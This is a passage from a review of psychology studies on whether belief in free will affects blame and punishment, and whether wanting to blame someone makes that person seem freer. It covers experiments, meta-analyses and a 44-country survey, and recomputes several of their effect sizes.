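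The ordinary definition of free will, like Nahmias's, combines an ability with an opportunity. Someone who says that people have free will could mean that their minds are good at making choices, that they face few obstacles, or both. Measuring general belief in free will is therefore a poor way to separate freedom of action from mental capacity.

Lam and Yeung also call for research on the difference between having free will and being able to exercise it. A participant might say that Dana, like any healthy adult, has free will even when someone is pointing a gun at her, but still excuse her because she can't exercise her free will.

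### Reading arguments against free will

Shariff, Greene and colleagues (2014), in *Free Will and Punishment*, predicted that people who doubt free will would favor retribution less. Retribution means making an offender suffer because he deserves it. Consequentialist punishment instead aims at a benefit, such as deterring others or reforming the offender, and may make sense even if nobody deserves to suffer.

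Their first study surveyed 244 Americans. People who believed more strongly in free will thought retribution should matter more in criminal punishment (standardized coefficient 0.24), but their belief was unrelated to support for consequentialist punishment (−0.02). The coefficient for retribution fell to 0.16 after the researchers controlled for age, gender, education, religiosity and politics.

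In the second study, 46 students read either a passage by the biologist Francis Crick rejecting free will or a passage on another topic. They then acted as jurors in the case of a man who had beaten someone to death. The man would first receive a two-year treatment that was almost certain to reform him, and both sides agreed that detaining him afterwards would deter nobody. Any further prison time would therefore be mainly retribution. Students who had read Crick's argument recommended about five years, compared with about ten in the other group.

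In the third study, 88 students read popular-science articles. Some of the articles described brain research suggesting that actions do not always follow from conscious intentions, without mentioning free will. Students who read these articles gave the killer a shorter sentence and blamed him less (5.48 against 6.03 on a scale from 1 to 7). The lower blame statistically accounted for part of the difference in sentences.

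Of the four studies, only this one measured blame for a particular act, and the articles may have lowered it for another reason. Someone who reads that conscious intentions don't control movements may conclude that the killer's decisions were bypassed, as many people seem to do when they read about determinism. They may then excuse him because he lacked control over his conduct rather than because he lacked options.

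The effects were also surprisingly large. In separate pretests with about 200 people each, the Crick passage and the brain articles each lowered belief in free will by about a third of a standard deviation (calculated from the published statistics). But the Crick passage lowered sentences by 0.82 standard deviations, and the articles lowered sentences by 0.45 and blame by 0.52. If the reading affected these judgments only by weakening belief in free will, the judgments should have changed less than the belief did, unless the belief measure was very noisy. Chance could easily have inflated the results in such small samples.

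The fourth study followed students through a ten-week neuroscience course. Their recommended sentences fell from 3.41 to 2.91 on the seven-point scale, while those of students in a geography course fell from 3.32 to 3.08. Only the first drop was statistically significant, but the two drops did not differ significantly from each other (p = .64). The study therefore provides little evidence that learning neuroscience made students more lenient. Neuroscience students who felt they had learned the most about the brain reduced their sentences more, but grades did not predict the change.

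### Larger experiments with little effect

Monroe and colleagues tested the same idea on 1,080 people recruited online. (One caption gives 1,024, but the statistical tests match 1,080.) One group rewrote 15 statements such as "All behavior is determined by brain activity" in their own words, and the other did the same with 15 neutral facts, for example about oceans. Everyone then did one of three tasks. Some could steal up to a dollar from another worker. The rest learned that one worker had stolen 80 cents from another, and either rated how much they blamed the thief or decided how much to fine him.

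The statements clearly lowered agreement with "I have free will" (d = 0.64), but they had no detectable effect on stealing, blame or fines. The table compares these results with those of Shariff and colleagues. Positive numbers mean that reading material against free will made people more lenient.

| Study | People | Judgment | Cohen's d (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shariff and colleagues, Study 2 | 46 | Sentence | 0.82 (0.22 to 1.42) |
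| Shariff and colleagues, Study 3 | 88 | Sentence | 0.45 (0.03 to 0.87) |
| Shariff and colleagues, Study 3 | 88 | Blame | 0.52 (0.10 to 0.94) |
| Monroe and colleagues, Study 1 | 352 | Blame | 0.06 (−0.14 to 0.27) |
| Monroe and colleagues, Study 1 | 365 | Fine | −0.13 (−0.34 to 0.07) |

The first three intervals are calculated from the published figures. The last row has a minus sign because, going by the published test statistic, people who had read the statements against free will fined the thief slightly more. The two blame results are compatible if the true effect is small, between 0.10 and 0.27. The earlier experiment's drop in blame, half a standard deviation, is well outside the later interval. However, one experiment concerned a killing and the other concerned 80 cents, and arguments against free will might affect blame differently in the two cases.

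The statements may also have changed general belief in free will by less than the d of 0.64. That figure is for the item "I have free will," which is about oneself and which participants rated immediately after rewriting the arguments. The difference was only 0.21 on a longer questionnaire, the Free Will subscale of the Free Will Inventory.

In their second study, Monroe and colleagues approached 275 people on a public beach in Rhode Island. Each person read one of six arguments against free will, an argument for it, or no argument. The arguments against free will were based on genes and environment, brain scanning, Crick's passage, determinism, a supercomputer that predicts the future, and destiny. Everyone then read about a person who had done something wrong. None of the arguments significantly changed how much people blamed that person or how wrong they found the behavior.

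Each group had only about 34 people. Even with all six arguments combined, the study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was at least d = 0.40, so the results are weak evidence against a small effect. The researchers also didn't ask participants about their own belief in free will, so the arguments may have failed to persuade them.

### A meta-analysis of 145 experiments

*Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences* (Genschow, Cracco and colleagues, 2022) is a meta-analysis of 145 experiments that tried to change belief in free will, 95 of them unpublished. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, which helps when each is too small to be conclusive. The table gives the paper's estimates of how arguments against free will affected various outcomes. Hedges' g is Cohen's d with a slight correction for small samples.

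| Outcome | Experiments | Hedges' g (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in free will | 119 | −0.29 (−0.35 to −0.22) |
| Belief in determinism | 53 | 0.17 (0.09 to 0.24) |
| Antisocial behavior | 23 | 0.33 (0.11 to 0.55) |
| Punishment | 9 | −0.15 (−0.36 to 0.07) |

The arguments change people's stated beliefs, but only a little. The effect on belief in free will was larger in published experiments (−0.51) than in unpublished ones (−0.23), which suggests that researchers were more likely to publish successful experiments. The effect in unpublished experiments was still clearly different from zero.

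The arguments apparently made people behave worse, for example by cheating or refusing to help, but mainly in small experiments. Large experiments tended to find no effect, and the overall effect disappeared when the researchers corrected for this pattern. *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?* reports five studies, with about 2,500 people in total, that largely failed to reproduce a well-known effect on cheating. The meta-analysis already includes at least two of these studies.

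The estimate for punishment was in the direction that Shariff and colleagues predicted, but it was not significant, and it also fell to zero after correction. Genschow and colleagues warn that such corrections are unreliable with so few experiments. The meta-analysis therefore provides no good evidence of an effect, but it does not rule out a moderate reduction in punishment, which lies within the uncorrected interval. Genschow and colleagues also describe a study of professional judges whose belief in free will fell after they read a text against it, but whose judgments did not change.

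The meta-analysis did not estimate effects on blame separately. A judge could blame an offender less and still give him the same sentence, as people did with Jeff, the man with schizophrenia, so finding no effect on punishment doesn't show that blame is also unaffected.

### Belief and punitiveness in 44 countries

Surveys have produced more consistent results. *Free will belief predicts everyday punitiveness across 44 countries* (Walton, Kirkland and Bastian, 2026) surveyed 8,917 adults. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with five statements, such as "People have complete free will". They also read ten short accounts of ordinary wrongdoing and rated from 1 to 7 how much each person deserved punishment. In one account, a driver keeps the extra change after paying for parking. In another, a driver dents a parked car and leaves without contacting the owner.

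Average belief in free will was 3.72 and average punitiveness was 4.33. Within countries, people whose belief was one standard deviation stronger rated the wrongdoers 0.11 points more deserving of punishment (confidence interval 0.09 to 0.13), which is about a tenth of the standard deviation in punitiveness (1.12). This analysis included 8,150 people and controlled for age, gender, religiosity and politics. The large sample makes it very unlikely that the relationship is due to chance, but belief in free will accounts for only about 1% of the variation in punitiveness. Religiosity was a better predictor, at 0.18 points.

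Differences between countries accounted for 8.6% of the variation in belief in free will. Punitiveness tended to be higher in countries with stronger average belief, by 0.24 points for each standard deviation. But Walton and colleagues found that average scores might not be comparable between countries. For instance, if people in one country tend to choose higher numbers on any scale, that country's averages for belief and punitiveness will both be high even if the two attitudes are unrelated.

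The statistical model allowed average punitiveness to vary between countries but estimated a single relationship between belief in free will and punitiveness within them. The result is an average for the whole sample, so the relationship could be stronger in some countries and absent in others. The researchers also compared average belief in free will with average support for the death penalty in the 38 countries that had data on both. They found no significant relationship, but 38 countries are too few to rule one out.

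The survey asked what the driver deserves, which is a closer measure of blame than the length of a prison sentence. But the answers don't distinguish people who think the driver deserves harsh criticism from those who only think that bad acts call for penalties.

### Why the surveys and experiments can both be right

Belief in free will predicts punitiveness in surveys, but the survey results also imply that experiments that change the belief should find almost no effect on punitiveness. The small effects found in these experiments are therefore consistent with the surveys.

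If the whole relationship in the 44-country survey is causal, a fall in belief of one standard deviation would reduce punitiveness by about 0.10 standard deviations. The average experiment lowers belief by only 0.29 standard deviations, so it should reduce punitiveness by 0.29 × 0.10, or about 0.03 standard deviations. An experiment would need nearly 40,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. Even with the stronger relationship that Shariff and colleagues found in their survey (0.24), the expected reduction is only 0.07, and the experiment would need about 6,500 participants. Both expected reductions are within the meta-analysis's confidence interval for punishment.

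A long-held belief may also influence judgments more than one formed by reading a short text. Genschow and colleagues point out that people with strong beliefs are the hardest to persuade, and that those who do change their minds may hold the new belief only weakly. The change seems to fade quickly. It averaged 0.38 standard deviations when researchers measured belief right after the text, but 0.21 when participants did another task first. Repeated exposure might have a larger effect.

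Alternatively, the relationship may not be causal at all. Belief in free will correlates with religious and conservative views and with the belief that the world is just, and any of these could make people more punitive. Walton and colleagues controlled for religiosity and politics, but not for belief in a just world. Related beliefs can be hard to separate. *It Is Belief in Dualism, and Not Free Will, That Best Predicts Helping* reports that helping is better predicted by belief in dualism, the view that the mind or soul is separate from the body. Genschow and colleagues found that arguments against free will weaken belief in dualism at least as much as belief in free will, so any effect of those arguments in an experiment might come from the change in belief in dualism.

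Wanting to punish wrongdoers could also lead people to believe in free will. The measures may overlap too. Genschow and colleagues describe belief in free will as reflecting the belief that people are responsible for their actions because they can control them. A questionnaire based on that description would partly measure views about responsibility, which would probably correlate with views about punishment even if belief in free will had no effect on them.

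### From people in general to one wrongdoer

A person's general belief in free will, like the truth of determinism, is the same in every till case, so it can't explain why they would blame Dana less at gunpoint than in the free case. Someone who is certain that humans have free will can still think that Dana had no real choice at gunpoint, and someone who doubts that anyone has free will in the philosopher's sense can still see that she had fewer options there than she would alone at the till.

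The beach study suggests that people treat these questions separately. Most participants thought it "certainly correct" that the wrongdoer had free will (78%), had the capacity for choice (92%) and acted freely (73%), and these percentages did not differ significantly between groups that had read different arguments. Monroe and colleagues conclude that people's judgments of a particular person depend on what they think about that person's choice, not on their general belief in free will.

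This explanation fits the results well, but the beach study can't confirm it unless we know whether the arguments changed participants' general belief. Still, the explanation shows why the failed experiments are not evidence against the claim that freedom matters. If arguments against free will don't change how free the wrongdoer seems, even someone who bases blame only on freedom will blame him just as much.

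The positive result from the 44 countries is equally inconclusive, because Walton and colleagues did not ask participants how free the driver was when he left the dented car. Strong believers in free will might have thought it was easier for him to stay, or they might have agreed with everyone else about that but judged him more strictly.

General belief in free will may also change which facts about a person matter to observers. Plaks and Robinson (2015), in *Construal level and free will beliefs shape perceptions*, distinguish between controlling an act and having its goal in mind. In one example, J.G. plans to run over his rich uncle. While driving to his uncle's house and thinking about the murder, he tries to brake for a pedestrian, hits the accelerator by mistake and kills the pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. J.G. has the goal in mind but doesn't control the act. In another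 example, he is concentrating on his technique at shooting practice, not thinking about the murder, when a bullet happens to hit his uncle.

In one study by Plaks and Robinson, people who believed more strongly in free will assigned more responsibility to a person who controlled the act without having the goal in mind. Their belief made no difference when the person had the goal in mind but lacked control. The same pattern appeared in another study, in which the researchers manipulated belief in free will, but that study is weaker evidence about blame because the act saved a life. Plaks and Robinson report that stronger belief went with more extreme judgments in every case except when the person had the goal in mind but lacked control. A study that averages over many kinds of wrongdoing could therefore understate the effect in the cases where it occurs.

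A better test would measure general belief, vary whether the wrongdoer is under threat, and ask both how free he was and how much he is to blame. If general belief raises blame by making individuals seem freer, strong believers should distinguish more sharply than skeptics between Dana in the free case and Dana at gunpoint. Someone who thinks nobody is ever free has no reason based on freedom to treat the two cases differently, although he may still think the threat justifies taking the money. The experiment with the die came close to this design. In that experiment, the statements against free will did not significantly change how much the player's choice affected blame, but there were only 191 students, and the statements had no significant effect on their Free Will subscale scores.

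## Experiments on whether blame changes perceived freedom

Someone who is already angry with Dana may say that she was free to leave the money because that makes it easier to blame her. If many people think this way, ratings of freedom and blame will rise and fall together even if perceived freedom has no effect on blame. Researchers have tested whether blame affects perceived freedom by varying how good or bad an act is, keeping the person's options about the same, and asking participants how free the person was.

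### Blame and causation

The early evidence concerns causation rather than freedom. In *Culpable Causation*, Alicke (1992) reported four studies, with 958 students in total, that tested whether people exaggerate the causal role of whoever is most to blame, as his culpable control model later predicted.

In the first study, a speeding driver named John is hurrying home to hide either cocaine or an anniversary present. He hits another car and injures its driver, but another factor contributes to the accident, such as oil on the road or the other driver running a stop sign. Students had to name one primary cause. When John was hiding cocaine, 69 of 87 students (79%) named him, compared with 43 of 87 (49%) when he was hiding the present. The difference was smaller when they rated his causal role from 0 to 10 (6.50 against 5.70), and his motive had no significant effect on how much money they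 awarded the injured driver. Having to pick a single cause may have exaggerated the bias, especially if some students took the question to mean "Whose fault was it?"

In the second study, four mishaps each delay a man named Robert by the same amount of time, and he misses a concert. Students listed ways in which events could have gone differently. They mentioned the police stop 57 times when the police stopped Robert for speeding, and between 13 and 34 times when the police stopped him by mistake, depending on which of the other mishaps was his fault. But Robert could have chosen not to speed and could do nothing about a mistaken stop, so students may have been responding to how much control he had rather than how much they blamed him.

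The third study has a similar problem. Jack and Henry are rivals for a promotion. The company president finds a letter in Jack's desk drawer calling Henry an alcoholic, and Henry loses his job. Students gave Jack 49% of the blame if he had written the letter and 10% if somebody had sent it to him. They also thought Jack had done more to cause everything that followed, including Henry's divorce, if he had written it. That may be bias, but writing such a letter also contributes more to what follows than receiving one.

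The fourth study is the most informative because it compares the effect of blame with the effect of the causal facts. A man named Starn poisons his business partner, either on purpose or by carelessly reaching for the wrong jar. Students rated Starn's causal role, relative to other possible causes, 0.81 points higher when he meant to kill. They rated it 5.93 points higher when the partner would have survived without the poison than when he would have died anyway, and 4.18 points higher when the poison alone was enough to kill him than when it wasn't. Blame may well distort judgments of causation, but in this story each of these facts changed the ratings at least five times as much as Starn's intention did.

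### Why the captain seems forced

In *Moral Judgments and Intuitions about Freedom*, Phillips and Knobe measured perceived freedom directly by asking people at a shopping mall in Durham, North Carolina, about a ship's captain caught in a storm. The ship will flood unless he lightens it by throwing something overboard. He throws his wife's expensive cargo into the sea in one version and his wife herself in the other.

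Other people read about a chief of surgery who orders a doctor to prescribe a drug. The hospital's rules require doctors to follow the chief's orders. The doctor knows that the drug will cure the patient in one version and kill her in the other. The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Statement | People | Cargo, or patient cured | Wife, or patient killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The captain was forced to do it | 52 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
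| The doctor was forced to prescribe the drug | 56 | 4.9 | 2.9 |
| The doctor did not really have the option of not prescribing it | 60 | 5.5 | 2.9 |

These differences are large (d of about 1.3, 0.9 and 1.2, calculated from the published statistics), but the samples are small. The doctor's reluctance does not explain them, because the doctor is reluctant in both versions, disliking the patient who recovers and liking the patient who dies.

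Phillips and Knobe think that people see someone as free when other options seem open, and that an option seems more open if it is morally right. Keeping the cargo and letting the ship sink is such a bad idea that it hardly seems to be an option. Keeping one's wife on board is obviously right, so it seems open even in a storm.

In Phillips and Knobe's account, people start by judging what the captain did *not* do, and they need not be angry with anybody. Someone who wants to blame him starts instead by condemning him and then looks for evidence that he was free. Freedom still influences blame in the usual way in Phillips and Knobe's account, because people decide that the captain could have kept his wife on board, conclude that he acted freely, and then think badly of him.

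If Phillips and Knobe are right, how free Dana seems depends on more than the gun. Dying to protect $200 is a poor option, so refusing to hand over the money shouldn't seem open to her. If the gunman told her to shoot a customer instead, refusing would seem right, so people should see her as less forced even though the threat is the same. This difference may not be a bias, since "forced" may ordinarily mean having no reasonable alternative. But in that case, a rating of how forced someone was is already partly a moral judgment, and researchers can't treat it as a neutral measure of freedom that people later use to decide on blame.

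Another weakness of the doctor story is that participants may have assumed that no hospital rule could really oblige a doctor to kill a patient. If so, the doctor would have had more freedom to refuse the fatal order, and the difference in ratings would accurately reflect that.

Phillips and Knobe also argue that having already condemned the doctor is not the only reason people see the doctor as free. In their last study, controlling for ratings of the doctor's options reduced the effect of the patient's fate on how moral the doctor seemed from .46 to .16. But the published statistics also allow the reverse analysis, in which controlling for how moral the doctor seemed reduces the effect of the patient's fate on perceived options from about .51 to .25. So condemning the doctor could explain about half of the difference in perceived options, but probably not all of it.

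A better test would lead participants to condemn the captain while keeping his options the same. He would throw the cargo overboard in both versions of the story, but one version would add that he beats his crew. If people see him as freer because they want to blame him, they should judge the cruel captain less forced to throw the cargo overboard. Phillips and Knobe's account predicts no difference, because keeping the cargo is equally foolish in both versions.

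### Wanting to punish

Clark, Luguri and colleagues (2014), in *Free to punish*, proposed that people believe in free will partly because they want to hold others responsible for wrongdoing. The proposal covers both the free will that people ascribe to a particular wrongdoer and their general belief in free will. Clark's dissertation, *A motivated account of free will belief*, reports ten studies of it. Among the results:

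- People thought that morally bad historical figures had more freedom of choice in their lives than morally good ones.
- Thinking about other people's immoral acts made the actor seem to have more free will, but thinking about one's own immoral acts did not.
- After an apparently real case of cheating in their class, students believed more strongly in free will in general, and a stronger wish to punish accounted for the increase.
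- Belief in free will was related to crime and homicide rates across countries.

The relationship with crime rates is weak evidence, since countries differ in many ways. The contrast between one's own acts and other people's is more interesting, because Phillips and Knobe's account does not obviously predict it. A theft is equally wrong whoever commits it, and leaving the money alone is an equally good option. A wish to punish would produce the contrast, because people rarely want to punish themselves. However, people also know more about the pressures behind their own wrongdoing than behind other people's, and this may be why their own acts seem less free.

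Clark, Shniderman and colleagues added good acts to the comparison in *Are morally good actions ever free?* (2018). They gave each of 175 students one of three news stories about expensive lasers for a children's cancer hospital. In the stories, a thief steals the lasers, an administrator buys them, or a donor gives them to the hospital.

| Average rating | Steals | Buys | Donates |
|---|---|---|---|
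| Free will of the person (1 to 7) | 6.05 | 4.56 | 5.71 |
| General belief in free will (1 to 5) | 3.75 | 3.49 | 3.68 |

Students attributed much more free will to the thief and the donor than to the administrator (d = 1.24 and 1.04). The small difference between the thief and the donor was not significant, and neither were the differences in general belief in free will. Students' blame of the thief partly accounted for the extra free will they attributed to him, but the mediation analysis was also significant with blame and free will swapped. Clark and colleagues conclude that the two probably influence each other.

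The administrator is an odd comparison, however, because buying equipment is part of his job and he could get into trouble for refusing. Nobody expects the thief to steal or the donor to give. Students may simply have noticed that the administrator had less choice.

Two larger experiments, with 451 and 784 people, avoided this problem by comparing bad acts with good ones. In both, a store manager either steals from his company or gives up his bonus to pay for a scheme that raises the company's profits. People rated his free will higher when he stole, by 0.66 points out of 9 in one experiment (d of about 0.5) and 0.29 points in the other (d of about 0.3).

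These experiments also varied the amount of money, which was either $24,000 or $9.2 million. People recommended harsher punishment for the larger theft and a bigger reward for the larger gain, but the amount did not significantly affect how much free will they ascribed to John. This is a problem for the idea that wanting to punish someone makes him seem freer. In the experiment with 784 people, those who recommended more punishment or reward did ascribe more free will to John. If that relationship were entirely causal, the larger amounts should have raised free will ratings by roughly a quarter of a point, and the experiment had nearly a 90% chance of detecting such an increase. Clark and colleagues suggest that even a weak wish to punish may be enough to make a bad act seem free. That would explain why the larger amount had no significant effect, but it also makes the theory harder to test.

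### Bad acts or unexpected acts

Monroe and Ysidron (2019) repeated some of the 2014 experiments and offered a different explanation. In their view, any departure from a norm makes a person seem to have more free will, whether the act is good, bad or merely strange. People can explain expected behavior by the norm, but when somebody departs from it, they infer that he chose to, even if they have no desire to punish him.

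In the replications, people attributed more free will to someone who had done something bad than to someone who had done something neutral, but their general belief in free will did not consistently increase. A new experiment supported the explanation that unusual acts, whether good or bad, make a person seem to have more free will. This explanation also fits the story about the lasers, since stealing from a hospital and donating to one are both unusual.

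Clark, Winegard and Shariff (2019), in *Motivated free will belief*, replied with 14 new studies of 4,014 people. They preregistered seven, recording their plans before collecting the data. In eight of the studies, participants thought the bad act departed from norms no more than the comparison act did, but still ascribed more free will after reading about the bad act. The published version, *Motivated Free Will Belief* (2021), also combined the available evidence in three meta-analyses.

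| Effect of bad acts on | Studies | People | Correlation | Approximate d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free will of the person | 22 | 7,619 | .25 | 0.5 |
| General belief in free will | 27 | 8,100 | .13 | 0.3 |
| General belief, possible confounds removed | 26 | 7,953 | .12 | 0.2 |

Both sides therefore agree that people usually ascribe more free will to a wrongdoer than to someone who does something neutral. They disagree about why, and about whether general belief in free will also changes. The meta-analyses make a small change in general belief likely. An experiment with 100 people in each group would miss an effect of d = 0.26 more than half the time, so a few failed replications are not surprising.

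If the small increase in general belief lasts, it might also help explain the weak relationship between belief in free will and punitiveness that Walton and colleagues found in 44 countries.

The reply works well against the simplest version of Monroe and Ysidron's explanation, but it doesn't show that the wish to punish makes wrongdoers seem freer. Not doing a bad act is always a better option, however common the act is. Phillips and Knobe would therefore expect wrongdoers to seem freer even when participants don't want to punish anyone.

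These explanations are hard to tell apart in Nahmias and colleagues' story about Jeremy, whose actions a supercomputer predicts before his birth. More students thought he could have chosen otherwise when he robbed a bank than when he went jogging or saved a child. Clark, Winegard and Baumeister (2019), in *Forget the Folk*, suggest that students refused to accept determinism when they wanted to hold him responsible. This might also help explain why people hold a vividly described murderer responsible in Nichols and Knobe's determined universe. But Phillips and Knobe's account fits Jeremy just as well, because not robbing a bank is a good option and letting a child burn is a terrible one.

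*Forget the Folk* reports a result that points more clearly to motivation. Participants who read that people could be morally responsible even without free will became less inclined to say that free will is compatible with determinism. The passage removed a reason for wanting free will to exist without changing anyone's options. However, participants were answering a philosophical question, not judging how free a particular wrongdoer was.

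People don't always see immoral acts as freer. In *People Are Not Sure What Free Will is*, participants ascribed less free will to immoral actors than to neutral ones, although they were slightly more inclined to punish the immoral ones. The meta-analyses also found that the size of the effect depended on the story and the question asked. That would make sense if participants judge freedom by what the story implies about a person's options, as well as by how they feel about that person.

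### Revising blame after new evidence

If people distort evidence to justify blaming someone, they should resist information that favors that person. Monroe and Malle (2019) tested this in *People Systematically Update Moral Judgments of Blame*. Participants judged a person who had violated a norm, learned something new about what caused the event or what the person had in mind, and then judged again. They lowered blame after mitigating information as readily as they raised it after aggravating information, even when another task occupied part of their attention. They did show a bias when judging members of a group they did not belong to.

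Suppose people learn that Dana took $200 from the till, become angry with her, and then learn about the gun. If they were strongly biased toward blame, they should doubt that the gun took away much of her choice and forgive her only a little. Monroe and Malle's results suggest that most people would forgive her readily.

This is good evidence against a strong bias, but it does not rule out a weaker one. The participants rated blame, not freedom, so the experiments can't show whether perceived freedom was too high to begin with. People could start with slightly too much blame and still revise it evenly in both directions. Alicke also expects little bias when the evidence is clear, and a plain statement that someone had no choice is very clear evidence. His theory is easier to test with ambiguous evidence, such as testimony from a witness who says she may have seen a gun.

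### Influence in both directions

The results make most sense if freedom affects blame and moral judgment also affects perceived freedom. If freedom affected blame but not the reverse, the captain should seem just as forced whatever he throws overboard. Martin and Cushman's doctor is hard to explain if the influence runs only from blame to freedom. People thought better of his character when he chose the better treatment than when he had no alternative, so he should have seemed less in control when he chose it. Instead, he seemed more in control and got slightly more punishment.

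Blame's effect on perceived freedom also seems too weak to explain some of the evidence by itself. When Monroe and colleagues varied how impaired an attacker's free will was, the data fit about equally well whether perceived choice affected blame or blame affected perceived choice. The second order would require each standard deviation of blame to raise perceived choice by nearly 0.6 standard deviations. The story about the lasers raised blame by 1.4 standard deviations. If the other stories in the meta-analysis raised blame by about as much, their average effect on ascribed free will, 0.5 standard deviations, comes to less than 0.4 for each standard deviation of blame. The comparison is rough because the stories and scales differ, but it suggests that blame explains only part of the link between impairment and perceived choice.

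Blame's influence on perceived freedom is the biggest problem for correlations among people who read the same story. For example, those who thought Bill acted freely when he killed his family in a determined universe also blamed him much more, but they may have called him free because they blamed him. Random assignment makes comparisons between different versions of a story safer, since a participant's anger cannot affect which version they read. But adding a gun to the story usually also changes whether refusing is the right thing to do. People may first decide that Dana was right to hand over the money and then, for that reason, see her as both forced and blameless.

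Judgments of mental capacity could have the same problem. Alicke suggested in 1992 that anger at a terrible crime may lead people to overestimate the defendant's capacity to act rationally, and that this may partly explain public hostility to the insanity defense. Peter Ditto, who worked with Clark on the 2014 studies, gave the Yale Daily News a related example. When courts decide whether to try an adolescent as an adult, a more severe crime can seem more freely chosen, although its severity does not make the offender more mature.

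None of the experiments in this exchange asked about mental capacity, so it is only a guess that blame also raises perceived capacity. If it does, blame causes some of the correlation between the two. Experiments that use horrifying crimes could then also understate how much capacity matters, because participants would be least willing to believe that those offenders were impaired.
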